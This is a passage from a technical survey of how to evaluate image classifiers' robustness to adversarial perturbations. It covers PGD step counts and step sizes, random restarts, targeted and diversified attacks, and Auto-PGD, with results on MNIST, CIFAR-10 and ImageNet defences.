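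In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for such tests. The colleagues included Kurakin and Goodfellow, two of the three inventors of logit pairing, and Athalye, one of the three researchers who had broken the released model. The common advice to run thousands of steps comes from these guidelines and the 2018 experiments, but Carlini and colleagues did not prescribe a fixed number. They estimated 100 or 1,000 steps at ε = 8/255, and noted that an attack with very few steps can also be correct but takes much more thought and care.

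Their rule of thumb is that the necessary number of steps grows in proportion to ε and shrinks in proportion to the step size:

number of steps ≈ c · ε / α

The factor c is the total distance a pixel could travel during the run, as a multiple of the radius. More complex data may need a larger c. The tests of this period had very different values:

| Test | ε, in levels | Steps × step size | c |
|---|---|---|---|
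| Kannan and colleagues, ImageNet | 16 | 10 × 2 | 1.25 |
| Mosbach and colleagues, MNIST, short run | 76.5 | 40 × 2.55 | 1.3 |
| Mosbach and colleagues, CIFAR-10, short run | 16 | 10 × 2 | 1.25 |
| Mosbach and colleagues, CIFAR-10, long run | 16 | 400 × 4 | 100 |
| *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, longest run | 16 | 2,000 × 1 | 125 |
| Carlini and colleagues, upper estimate | 8 | 1,000 × 1 | 125 |
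| Mosbach and colleagues, MNIST, long run | 76.5 | 200 × 50 | 131 |

The attacks that made logit pairing and logit squeezing look robust had a c (the number of steps times the step size, divided by ε) only slightly above 1, the minimum for reaching the edge of the allowed region from the original image. The stronger attacks had a c of 100 or more, which means at least 400 steps with a step size of ε/4. No theory singles out 100. The rule also cannot hold for every step size, because it treats a few large steps as equivalent to many small ones, and large steps can jump over a maximum.

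### The doubling test

Nobody knows in advance how many steps an attack on a new model needs, so Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the number of steps for at least a few inputs, and adding steps until the curve levels off. A simpler check is to double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original number was too small.

Shafahi and colleagues published figures that can be used to test this rule. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with logit squeezing and noise, and attacked it at ε = 8/255 using a margin-based loss. Because the number of steps does not always double from one row to the next, the last column gives the average change per doubling.

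| Steps | Accuracy | Change per doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% | |
| 40 | 45.33% | −4.4 |
| 100 | 42.36% | −2.2 |
| 400 | 41.58% | −0.4 |
| 1,000 | 40.94% | −0.5 |

Twenty steps clearly fail the test. After 20 steps, the network looked more robust than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained one, which had an accuracy of 46.90% with the same kind of loss. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that their network was the less robust of the two under the strongest attacks, but they still described the effect of the extra steps as small. Taken literally, the test also rules out 400 steps, because accuracy was still falling. A tester who ignores changes of about half a point would probably stop at 100 steps, with accuracy 1.4 points higher than after 1,000.

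With added restarts, accuracy stopped falling earlier and at a higher level. Under a cross-entropy attack, the same network's accuracy fell from 52.3% with one run to 49.86% with eight, and a ninth run did not change it. A tester who varied only the number of restarts would have estimated the network's robust accuracy at about 50%, roughly nine points above the result of the 1,000-step attack with the other loss.

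The doubling test can also pass because an attack has stalled. In the earlier single-pixel example, the loss is u − u²/8, where u lies between −8 and 8. If the model makes a mistake once the loss exceeds 1.75, every u between about 2.6 and 5.4 gives an adversarial example. An attack that starts at u = 0 with a step size of 1 finds one at its third step. With a step size of 6, it moves to u = 6, where the loss is 1.5 and the slope is negative, so the next step returns it to 0. It then keeps alternating between 0 and 6. The attack fails after 10, 20 or 1,000 steps, so doubling the number of steps doesn't change the result, and the tester wrongly concludes that the input is robust.

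A small step size can also stall an attack by leaving it stuck at a minor local maximum. In either case, more steps don't help, but a different step size may, and Carlini and colleagues advise testers to try several.

An attack that doesn't use gradients can reveal that PGD has stalled. It has less information about the model than PGD, so it should succeed less often. If it succeeds more often, Carlini and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of gradient masking. Mosbach and colleagues shared their networks in their code repository, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, and encouraged others to look for ways to break them with less computation. *Square Attack* (2019) describes one such attack, which changes randomly chosen squares of the image and evaluates the model after each change, without computing a gradient.

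A single run of this attack, with at most 20,000 evaluations per image, reduced the accuracy of the MNIST network with logit squeezing to 2.6%. One long run of PGD had reduced it to 39.0%, and 10,000 such runs to 5.0%. For clean logit pairing on MNIST, the single run reduced accuracy to 6.1%, close to the 4.1% that PGD reached with 10,000 restarts. The two defences had therefore greatly increased the computation PGD needed, but an attack that didn't use the gradient could find nearly as many adversarial examples as 10,000 runs of PGD, or more, with a hundredth as many evaluations of the model.

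## 2018 to 2019: what random restarts add

The 10,000 restarts that broke logit squeezing on MNIST took up to two million gradient computations per image, which few testers can run for every new model. The benefit of fewer restarts depends on how often a single run succeeds, which varies enormously between images. Work from 2019 and 2020 showed that a different loss or better starting points can help more than hundreds of ordinary restarts.

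### The restart formula

Take one model, one input and fixed attack settings. The random starting point then decides whether a run succeeds. Let p be the share of the ball from which a run leads to an adversarial example. Each run fails with probability 1 − p, and because the starting points are independent, all of R runs fail with probability (1 − p)^R. Therefore

probability that at least one of R runs succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^R

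If a single run breaks the input with probability p = 0.5, two runs have a 75% chance of breaking it and ten runs have a 99.9% chance. If p = 0.001, it takes about 693 runs to reach a 50% chance and about 2,302 to reach 90%. At 100 steps per run, 2,302 runs require about 230,000 gradient computations for a single image.

The formula also shows that a few failed runs rule out only large values of p. If all R runs fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that p is below roughly 3/R. Twenty failed runs are compatible with a p of almost 14%, and 1,000 with a p of 0.3%.

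A test set mixes inputs with very different values of p, and the measured robust accuracy after R runs is on average the mean of (1 − p)^R over all of them. Suppose that 45% of the images are truly robust (p = 0), another 45% have p = 0.9, 5% have p = 0.1 and the last 5% have p = 0.001. The expected results are:

| Runs per image | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% |
| 10 | 51.7% |
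| 50 | 49.8% |
| 100 | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 46.8% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% |

A tester who doubles the number of restarts from 50 to 100 would see accuracy fall by only 0.3 points and would probably stop there, 4.5 points above the true value. The first runs break the easy images. Nearly all the remaining breakable images have p = 0.001, so 50 more runs break only about one in twenty of them.

If each run succeeds with a small probability p, the probability that at least one of R runs succeeds is about pR. With a fixed budget, doubling the number of steps and halving the number of runs helps only if it more than doubles p. That may happen if the short runs ended before they reached the edge of the ball, but longer runs leave p unchanged if the short ones had already settled at a local maximum.

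### Aiming at one class at a time

A low p can also come from the surrogate loss, as in the two-pixel example, where the margin loss led some runs towards the wrong rival. Gowal and colleagues' version uses a linear classifier with one input value and three classes, of which class 0 is correct. Class 2 overtakes class 0 if the input falls far enough, but class 1 never does so within the permitted range as the input rises. Only runs that start in the lower half of the range succeed, so p is 0.5 and at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time. In a more extreme version, class 2 leads class 1 only in a narrow strip near the lower end. At least one of two runs then succeeds 25% of the time, so p is about 0.13.

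Their alternative, MultiTargeted, gives each run its own target class t and maximises

z(t) − z(y)

The target changes with every restart, so with C classes the attack has tried every wrong class after C − 1 runs. In a linear classifier, each of these differences rises steadily in one direction, so the starting point no longer matters. Two runs always succeed in both one-dimensional examples. In the earlier example with two grey pixels, a run that targets class C reaches the corner u = −8, v = 8, where the loss is +2, from any starting point in the square, including the unaltered image.

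Gowal and colleagues then generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. They set the input to zero and the radius to one, drew all weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, and took the class with the highest logit at zero as the correct one. When an adversarial example existed, two ordinary runs found one 96.16% of the time, compared with 100% for MultiTargeted. The ordinary runs never failed when both wrong classes could overtake the correct one, because any run ended at an adversarial example. When only one could, they succeeded 92.39% of the time. With more classes, ordinary restarts again did worst when few wrong classes could overtake the correct one. Good classifiers typically have few such classes, so the better the model, the more ordinary restarts may overstate its robustness.

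A theorem in the same paper shows that MultiTargeted finds the worst permitted change within C − 1 runs if the classifier is linear throughout the permitted region and the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The ℓ∞ ball is convex. The margin loss is the largest of the C − 1 logit differences, so its maximum over the ball is the largest of their separate maxima. Each run finds the maximum for its target if it has enough steps, because a linear function has no lower local maximum where PGD could get stuck.

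If the network were linear within the ball, nine failed runs would thus prove that an input is robust when there are ten classes, which no number of ordinary runs can do. Deep networks are at best roughly linear there. The guarantee disappears if the network maps the ball to a non-convex set of logits, and Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which ordinary PGD is more likely to succeed than MultiTargeted.

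### Where extra restarts stop helping

Gowal and colleagues measured how linear real networks are by computing the gradients at 100 random points around each of ten test images and checking how strongly they were concentrated in a few directions. The gradients of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were more concentrated than those of MNIST networks, which suggests the CIFAR-10 networks are closer to linear.

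Gowal and colleagues attacked four such CIFAR-10 networks with runs of 200 steps, giving both methods the same total number of runs. They tuned ordinary PGD separately for each network and used fixed settings for MultiTargeted, but MultiTargeted was still stronger on all four. On three of them it was significantly stronger even when it targeted only the two wrong classes with the highest logits. Ordinary PGD stagnated, and with hundreds of restarts it achieved less than MultiTargeted did with one run per target class. They concluded that for some images very few starting points lead to an adversarial example.

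The number of pixels helps to explain why. Suppose the difference between the dog and truck logits has a slope of size m at each of n pixels. A directed attack can change it by εmn, as FGSM does with a linear loss. At a random starting point, most of the pixels' contributions cancel out, and the typical change is only

ε · m · √(n/3)

For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, the typical random change is 96 times smaller than the largest possible one. With the earlier slope of 0.0002 per brightness level and ε = 8, a random start typically shifts the difference between the dog and truck logits by 0.05 instead of almost 5. If the dog logit leads by 0.16 at the original image, fewer than one random start in 1,000 puts the truck ahead. Nearly every run would therefore begin by climbing towards the dog, even if only the truck can overtake the correct class. In this simplified case, p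 is close to the 0.001 of the earlier calculation, although the classifier is linear and a single run targeted at the truck would succeed.

The comparison came out differently on MNIST. The table shows accuracy at ε = 0.3 after attacks with 1,000 steps per run. MultiTargeted divides its runs equally among the nine wrong classes, so each class gets 20 of the 180 runs or 180 of the 1,620.

| MNIST network | Ordinary PGD, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 1,620 runs |
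|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues' network of the same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues' smaller network | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

The smaller network was the most nearly linear, and it was the only one on which MultiTargeted beat ordinary PGD with an equal budget. On the other two, MultiTargeted needed nine times as many runs to do about as well as PGD. When the loss surface is strongly curved, a run can get stuck even if it aims at the right class, and splitting 180 runs among nine targets leaves 20 attempts at each. For Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the number of restarts therefore mattered much more than the choice of loss.

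The choice of attack also affected a comparison between two ImageNet networks from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. The network with denoising layers looked more robust than the one without under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. That paper's own comparison had used attacks aimed at a random class, so its finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the MultiTargeted result.

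All MultiTargeted runs used Adam with a decaying step schedule. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the step size was 0.1 for the first half of the run, 0.01 until three quarters of the way through, and 0.001 for the rest. For CIFAR-10, the radius ε is about 0.031, so the first step size is more than three times the radius and early steps can carry a pixel across the ball. The last is about ε/31, small enough for the attack to settle near a maximum. Gowal and colleagues found that a schedule can offset some of the effects of gradient masking without many steps, though the best schedule depends on the optimiser, the model and the data.

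### The record of Mądry's models

Mądry and colleagues kept public leaderboards for attacks on their MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. The leaderboard figures below are for the group's "secret" models, which are not the exact models in the 2017 tables, so the figures are not a continuation of the earlier results. The two attacks labelled "mixed losses" alternate between the margin loss and the nine targeted losses.

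| Data | Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD 20×10, from the leaderboard | 200 | 45.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD 1000×180, tuned | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | mixed losses, 1000×200 | 200,000 | 44.03% |
| MNIST | PGD 100×50, from the leaderboard | 5,000 | 89.62% |
| MNIST | PGD 100×50, tuned | 5,000 | 89.03% |
| MNIST | PGD 1000×1800, tuned | 1,800,000 | 88.21% |
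| MNIST | mixed losses, 1000×2000 | 2,000,000 | 88.36% |

On CIFAR-10, 900 times as much computation lowered accuracy by 0.70 points. Adding targeted losses lowered it by another 0.48 points with 11% more computation. (AutoAttack, the standard test since 2020, also includes targeted losses.) On MNIST, better settings alone lowered accuracy by 0.59 points, and 360 times as much computation lowered it by another 0.82 points. Targeted losses didn't help on MNIST.

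Gowal and colleagues then counted an image as broken if any of their attacks broke it. Accuracy stayed at 44.03% on CIFAR-10 and fell to 88.18% on MNIST, so they inferred that their best attack missed only a handful of adversarial examples. The agreement between attacks is limited evidence for this, because variants of PGD may all miss the same examples. However, the best attacks of the following year lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 44.00% on CIFAR-10 and 88.13% on MNIST.

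### A test with 1,000 restarts

A larger effect of restarts appeared in an appendix. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a network on ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, then continued on CIFAR-10 for five passes through the data. Its accuracy under a 20-step attack was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

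Raising the number of steps to 100, still without restarts, lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, who had led the tests of logit pairing, then independently evaluated the network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and measured an accuracy of 52.9%. A tester who had varied only the number of steps would have concluded that the attack could not lower accuracy much below 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that researchers at the time routinely used many steps but not multiple restarts.

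Some of the 4.3-point drop may come from a harder selection of images rather than from the restarts. Mosbach used 1,000 images from the test set, and accuracy on a random subset of that size can differ from accuracy on all 10,000 by about three points in either direction. Running the attack once, without restarts, on the same 1,000 images would have separated the two effects. The attack required up to 100,000 gradient computations per image, or a billion for the full test set, which explains the use of a subset.

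In *PDPGD*, Matyasko and Chau (2021) avoided this problem by testing every number of restarts on the same 1,000 images. Each run had 500 steps, and the networks in the table were adversarially trained.

| Data and radius | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 24.2% | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 91.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.325 | 73.4% | 62.9% | 59.0% |
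| MNIST, ε = 0.35 | 26.8% | 14.0% | 10.8% |

One hundred runs lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.8 points on MNIST at the usual radius of 0.3. At larger radii on MNIST, the drop was 14 to 16 points. These results make it less likely that restarts alone explain the drop for the pre-trained network, though that was a different and much more robust model. Gowal and colleagues also found that ordinary restarts helped much more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

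### Starting points that differ in the logits

Random starting points are far apart as images but produce nearly the same outputs from the network. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) measured this in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, using an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They drew ten random starting points for each of 100 images and computed the distances between the resulting logits, which averaged 0.38. Two steps of PGD from each point increased the average only to 0.43, because all of the runs optimized the same objective.

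Their method, output-diversified initialisation, spends the first few steps of each run spreading the logits apart. It draws a random number wᵢ between −1 and 1 for every class i, then takes sign steps that increase

Σᵢ wᵢ · z(i)

One draw may favour a high truck logit and a low dog logit, and the next may favour the opposite. Two steps of size ε were enough to raise the average distance to 6.41. PGD then starts from the resulting point with its usual loss, and every restart uses new random numbers.

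Tashiro and colleagues tested this on the secret CIFAR-10 model with 20 restarts of 20 steps each, including the two extra steps. Accuracy fell from 46.06% with ordinary starts to 44.45% with diversified ones. The diversified attack used 400 gradient computations per image, while ordinary PGD had used 180,000 to reach a slightly higher 44.51%. With 20 restarts of 150 steps and a decaying step size that began at ε, they reached 44.00%, just below the record for mixed losses, using 3,000 computations instead of 200,000.

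Their ordinary PGD used twice as many restarts as the leaderboard's but was weaker, leaving the model with 46.06% accuracy compared with 45.21%. Other differences between two versions of PGD can evidently matter more than doubling the restarts.

The gain on MNIST was much smaller. With 40 steps and 20 restarts, diversified starts lowered accuracy from 90.31% to 90.21%, and the result of 88.13% required 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller because the MNIST network has fewer non-linear layers, so variety in the image carries over to the logits more directly. This seems to conflict with the finding that the MNIST network behaves less linearly near its test images. A simpler explanation may be that attack runs on this network get stuck partway, wherever they start.

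They also attacked six recently published CIFAR-10 defences at ε = 8/255, with 20 steps per run:

| Defence | 1 run | 20 ordinary restarts | 20 diversified restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| B | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |
| C | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
| D | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% |
| E | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% |
| F | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |

Ordinary restarts lowered accuracy by less than one point for five of the six defences and by 3.2 points for defence C, and did not change the ranking. Diversified restarts lowered accuracy further for all six and moved C from third place to last. C's drop under ordinary restarts was four times as large as any other defence's, which was a sign that a single run was missing many adversarial examples, but it was not possible to tell from the drop how many.

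If a ranking stays the same under a few ordinary restarts, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is correct. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) relied on such a check to compare image models with two kinds of attention, the mechanism by which these models weigh different parts of an image. Three random restarts made the attacks more successful on both kinds but didn't change how they compared. The paper also used AutoAttack in some tests, so its conclusions don't rest on the restarts alone.

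Diversified starts and MultiTargeted make restarts more effective. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that both still need several runs to produce their variety, and proposes a search direction that varies the logits within a single run.

### Tuning one run before adding more

Restarts multiply the computation needed to try each setting, which is the practical reason to tune with a single run first, as Gowal and colleagues advise. Matyasko and Chau did this when choosing among seven step sizes and two losses. Single runs of 500 steps for all 14 combinations take 7,000 gradient computations per image and radius. With 100 restarts for each combination, the total would be 700,000.

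However, the best settings for one run may not be the best for many. Suppose one attack always breaks the same 60% of images and never breaks the others, while a second attack breaks any image with probability 0.5 on each run. The first does better on a single run, by 60% to 50%, but after ten runs it is still at 60% and the second has broken 99.9%. Tashiro and colleagues saw a milder form of this. Their first diversified run was sometimes less effective than the first ordinary one, because a random direction in the logits can lead to a poor local maximum, but the diversified attack overtook the ordinary one as they added restarts. A tester who compared only single runs would have rejected the better method in those cases. Comparing the best two or three settings again with about ten runs each takes little compute and can catch this mistake.

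## 2020: Auto-PGD, a step size that adapts to the budget

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that testers don't have to search for a good step size. They had done this search themselves in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), running PGD for 150 steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with six step sizes between ε and ε/75. For the ℓ∞ ball they chose ε/10, which worked best on average. Auto-PGD starts with a very large step and reduces it during the run, so the tester chooses only the number of steps.

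Croce and Hein had three complaints about ordinary PGD:

- The step size is fixed. This doesn't guarantee convergence even on easy problems, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen.
- The attack ignores the budget. Its tenth step is the same whether the run ends at 20 steps or at 1,000, and the loss usually levels off early.
- Nothing in the update depends on whether the loss has been rising, so a run that has stopped making progress carries on as before.

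Others had also noticed the effect of the step size. *WITCHcraft* (2019) reports that tuning the step size made a 40-step PGD attack on Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 model stronger than their own version.

### Why a fixed step stalls

Boyd and Mutapcic (2008), in *Subgradient Methods*, analysed steps of a fixed length γ on convex problems, which have no inferior local optimum where a search could get stuck. Suppose the search starts at most a distance R from the optimum and the slope never exceeds G. After k steps,

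gap between the best value found and the optimum ≤ G·R² / (2γk) + G·γ / 2

As the run gets longer, the term with k in it shrinks toward zero, but the term G·γ/2 remains. Only a smaller γ reduces it, and that also slows progress. In a numerical example with 3,000 steps, the run with the longest steps got close to the optimum first but finished furthest from it. Boyd's *Subgradient Methods for Constrained Problems* gives the same result for searches that project each step back into a convex set, as PGD does.

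The bound is smallest when γ = R/√k, so a run with four times as many steps should use steps half as long. In theory, a fixed step size can be a good choice if the tester bases it on the number of steps. But in practice R is unknown, and the loss of a deep network is neither convex nor concave.

A small enough constant step size does converge on a smooth function whose slope falls to zero at the optimum, because ordinary gradient steps shrink as they approach it. PGD on the ℓ∞ ball lacks this property because its sign steps never shrink. *Subgradient descent cannot converge for constant step size* (2018) gives the simplest case, the function |x|. A search that starts half a step from the minimum jumps to the point half a step away on the other side and keeps alternating between the two points.

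The same thing happens in attacks on large models. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) tracked the loss on five samples while attacking models that process both images and text. With a fixed step size, the attacks progressed normally at first, but after 100 to 200 steps the loss began to oscillate and the attacks alternated between success and failure. Shrinking the step size during the run reduced the oscillation. Five samples are too few to show how common this is, though *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) also reports that fixed-step PGD often cycles on inputs it cannot break.

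### The update

Auto-PGD adds momentum to the PGD step, which means that part of the previous move carries over into the next one. Each update has two stages:

z = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ]

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ]

As before, α is the step size. (In papers on Auto-PGD, the step size is η and α is the momentum weight, 0.75.) The point z is where ordinary PGD would go next. Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its last move. The first step has no previous move, so it is an ordinary PGD step. After each step, the algorithm stores the image if its loss is the highest so far.

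The initial step size is 2ε, the full width of the ball. From any starting point, a step this large moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge its gradient points towards, so z is a corner of the ball. Because these early steps are so large, Croce and Hein added momentum to keep some influence from the earlier direction.

The earlier single-pixel example shows the effect. The loss is u − u²/8 with u between −8 and 8, and the model makes a mistake once the loss exceeds 1.75. PGD with a fixed step of 16 goes from u = 0 to 8, then to −8, then back to 8, and never finds an adversarial example. Auto-PGD also begins by moving from 0 to 8. The gradient there is negative, so z is −8, and the update gives

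8 + 0.75 · (−16) + 0.25 · 8 = −2

At −2 the gradient is positive and z is 8. The next update gives

−2 + 0.75 · 10 + 0.25 · (−10) = 3

The loss at u = 3 is 1.875, so the third step produces an adversarial example. But momentum does not make the run settle, and the next step goes back to 8. The attack needs smaller steps to get closer to the peak at u = 4.

### When the step size is halved

Auto-PGD reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints and halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

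- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint did not halve the step size, and the run has found no new highest loss since then.

A run that bounces back and forth across a peak raises the loss on only about half of its steps, so it fails the 75% rule. Other cycles pass it. Suppose a run keeps repeating five steps, where the first four each raise the loss a little and the fifth undoes the gains. Then 80% of the steps are successful, but the loss never reaches a new high after the first cycle. This triggers the rule about new highs at the second checkpoint.

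After halving the step size, Auto-PGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there, because small steps can only search nearby and should start from the best point found. Croce and Hein call this a restart from the best point, but unlike a random restart, it continues the same run and doesn't try a new part of the ball.

The gaps between checkpoints shrink as the run goes on. The first comes after 22% of the budget. Each following gap is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. If pⱼ is the position of checkpoint j as a fraction of the budget, then p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and

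pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

A 100-step attack has eight checkpoints. The last column below shows the step size for ε = 8 brightness levels if the attack starts at 16 levels and halves the step size at every checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Halve if this many or fewer raised the loss | Step size afterwards, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 16 | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 14 | 4 |
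| 57 | 16 | 11 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 87 | 7 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 93 | 6 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 6 | 4 | 0.0625 |

The eighth halving hardly matters because at most one step is left. If a run keeps raising the loss, it may halve the step size less often and finish with a larger one.

Even if every checkpoint halves the step size, the steps add up to about 76ε, of which the first 22 contribute 44ε. A hundred steps of ε/4 add up to 25ε, and a hundred steps of ε/10 to 10ε. Auto-PGD therefore comes much closer to the long attacks that broke logit pairing than ordinary PGD does with the same number of steps, as measured by c from the 2018 tests (steps times step size, divided by ε). The projection undoes much of this movement, so c overstates how far the image travels.

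The rules add almost no computation, since Auto-PGD needs one forward and one backward pass per step, like PGD. The implementation in Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, also stores the gradient at the best image, so the attack can return there without recomputing it. The library separately records every image that fooled the model and counts an input as broken even if later steps undo the success, so the oscillation between success and failure in *Attention Hijacking* would not cause it to miss a success.

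### What a larger budget changes

The checkpoints are fractions of the budget, so a longer run spends more steps searching widely before it can reduce its step size. The step size stays at 2ε for at least 22 steps in a 100-step run, 88 in a 400-step run and 220 in a 1,000-step run. By step 100, the 100-step run may have reduced its step size to a hundredth of ε or less, while the 1,000-step run is still taking steps as wide as the whole ball. A larger budget therefore makes the loss rise more slowly at first, but in Croce and Hein's experiments it led to a higher final loss.

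The number of checkpoints stays at about eight, so a larger budget gives the attack more steps at each size rather than smaller final steps.

This complicates the doubling test. With fixed-step PGD, a single run of 1,000 steps also shows what the attack would have achieved after 25, 100 or 400 steps. With Auto-PGD, the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run are much weaker than a complete 100-step run, so a tester has to run each budget separately to compare them. For budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 steps, that takes 1,775 steps per image instead of 1,000.

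Little of Auto-PGD's original design remains when the budget is very small. Torchattacks runs it for ten steps by default. The first checkpoint then comes after two steps, and later ones come after every step, with the step size halved whenever the loss has failed to rise. The number of steps is the one setting that Auto-PGD doesn't set automatically, so a result reported without it is incomplete.

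### Six budgets against seven fixed step sizes

Croce and Hein first compared PGD with Auto-PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models from Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a different loss. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven fixed step sizes: 2ε, ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/100. They gave PGD the same momentum as Auto-PGD, so the attacks differed mainly in how they set the step size. They ran Auto-PGD with six budgets from 25 to 1,000 steps. Every attack used cross-entropy loss on 1,000 test images.

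Auto-PGD reached a higher average loss than every fixed step size at every budget, and it almost always produced the lowest robust accuracy. The fixed-step runs tended to level off at a lower loss. Only those with the smallest steps kept improving for longer, but they didn't end with better results.

The results fit the theory of fixed steps, but they come from models trained in only two ways. A higher average loss also doesn't guarantee more adversarial examples, because an attack can keep raising the loss on images the model already misclassifies.

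A second version of the experiment used PGD without momentum. On MNIST this made the attack weaker, with significantly lower loss and higher robust accuracy, so part of Auto-PGD's advantage over ordinary PGD there comes from momentum. Momentum made less difference on CIFAR-10.

### The test on 43 models

The larger test covered 43 published models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, most of them for CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein ran six versions of PGD on each model, using step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. All attacks, including Auto-PGD, had 100 steps and five restarts. They compared the attacks on three surrogate losses, including the DLR loss, a rescaled margin loss that they introduced in the same paper.

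The table shows the number of models on which Auto-PGD did at least as well as the best of the six PGD versions. It also compares the average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with that under the best single version, which for all three losses was PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | Models where Auto-PGD was best | Best fixed version, average | Auto-PGD, average | Difference in points |
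|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% | 0.84 |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% | 0.96 |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% | 1.94 |

The average gain was only one to two points. Changing the loss had a larger effect. PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4 lowered average accuracy by 4.4 points more with the margin loss than with cross-entropy.

For most models the gain over a well-chosen fixed step is smaller still. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD's advantage over the best of the six versions was just 0.13 points on the median model. But a tester doesn't know beforehand which version will be best, and running all six takes six times the computation. The following results are for cross-entropy and PGD without momentum:

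| Model | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.75% | 90.88% | 91.97% | 89.40% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 57.24% | 57.13% | 57.88% | 57.00% |
| CIFAR-10 model with a published accuracy of 46.19% | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
| CIFAR-10 model with a published accuracy of 32.32% | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
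| CIFAR-10 model with a published accuracy of 66.9% | 69.63% | 69.10% | 61.03% | 67.77% |

On the model with a published accuracy of 46.19%, the smallest of the three fixed steps was the best and the largest was more than four points worse. On the model at 32.32%, the order was reversed, and the smallest step gave a robust accuracy at least 12 points too high. Auto-PGD was the best or nearly the best on both without tuning. Its main benefit is protection against a bad choice of step size. Comparing its average over models with that of the best fixed version doesn't show this benefit.

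On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, changing the step size from ε/10 to ε/4 made a difference of only 0.1 points. The projection probably explains why small fixed steps do so well on such models. A pixel whose gradient keeps pointing out of the ball stays at the edge whatever the step size, and only pixels whose best value lies inside the ball bounce back and forth. *Rethinking PGD Attack* found about 87% of pixels at the edge after seven steps on a robust CIFAR-10 model, so a fixed step would leave few pixels in the wrong place.

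The model from Hendrycks and colleagues is the pre-trained network whose accuracy fell to 52.9% in a test with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 images. Auto-PGD lowered its accuracy to 57.00% with cross-entropy and 56.20% with the margin loss, so a better step size alone doesn't account for the drop to 52.9%.

Auto-PGD still benefits from random restarts. Croce and Hein report that going from a single 100-step run with cross-entropy to five runs lowered accuracy from 44.75% to 44.56% on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, and from 90.57% to 89.40% on their MNIST model. The larger drop on MNIST matches the earlier experiments with ordinary PGD. An adaptive step size can keep a run from bouncing around a peak, but the run can still miss a higher peak elsewhere in the ball.

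Step size mattered least for attacks limited by the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change. These attacks step along the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, rather than along its sign. Croce and Hein tested six models trained for this setting, five on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Auto-PGD most often lowered accuracy the most, but the differences with cross-entropy were small, and even a fixed step of 2ε worked well. All seven attacks were within about 0.2 points of one another on the CIFAR-10 models and within 0.4 on the ImageNet model.

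### Where a fixed step of 2ε won

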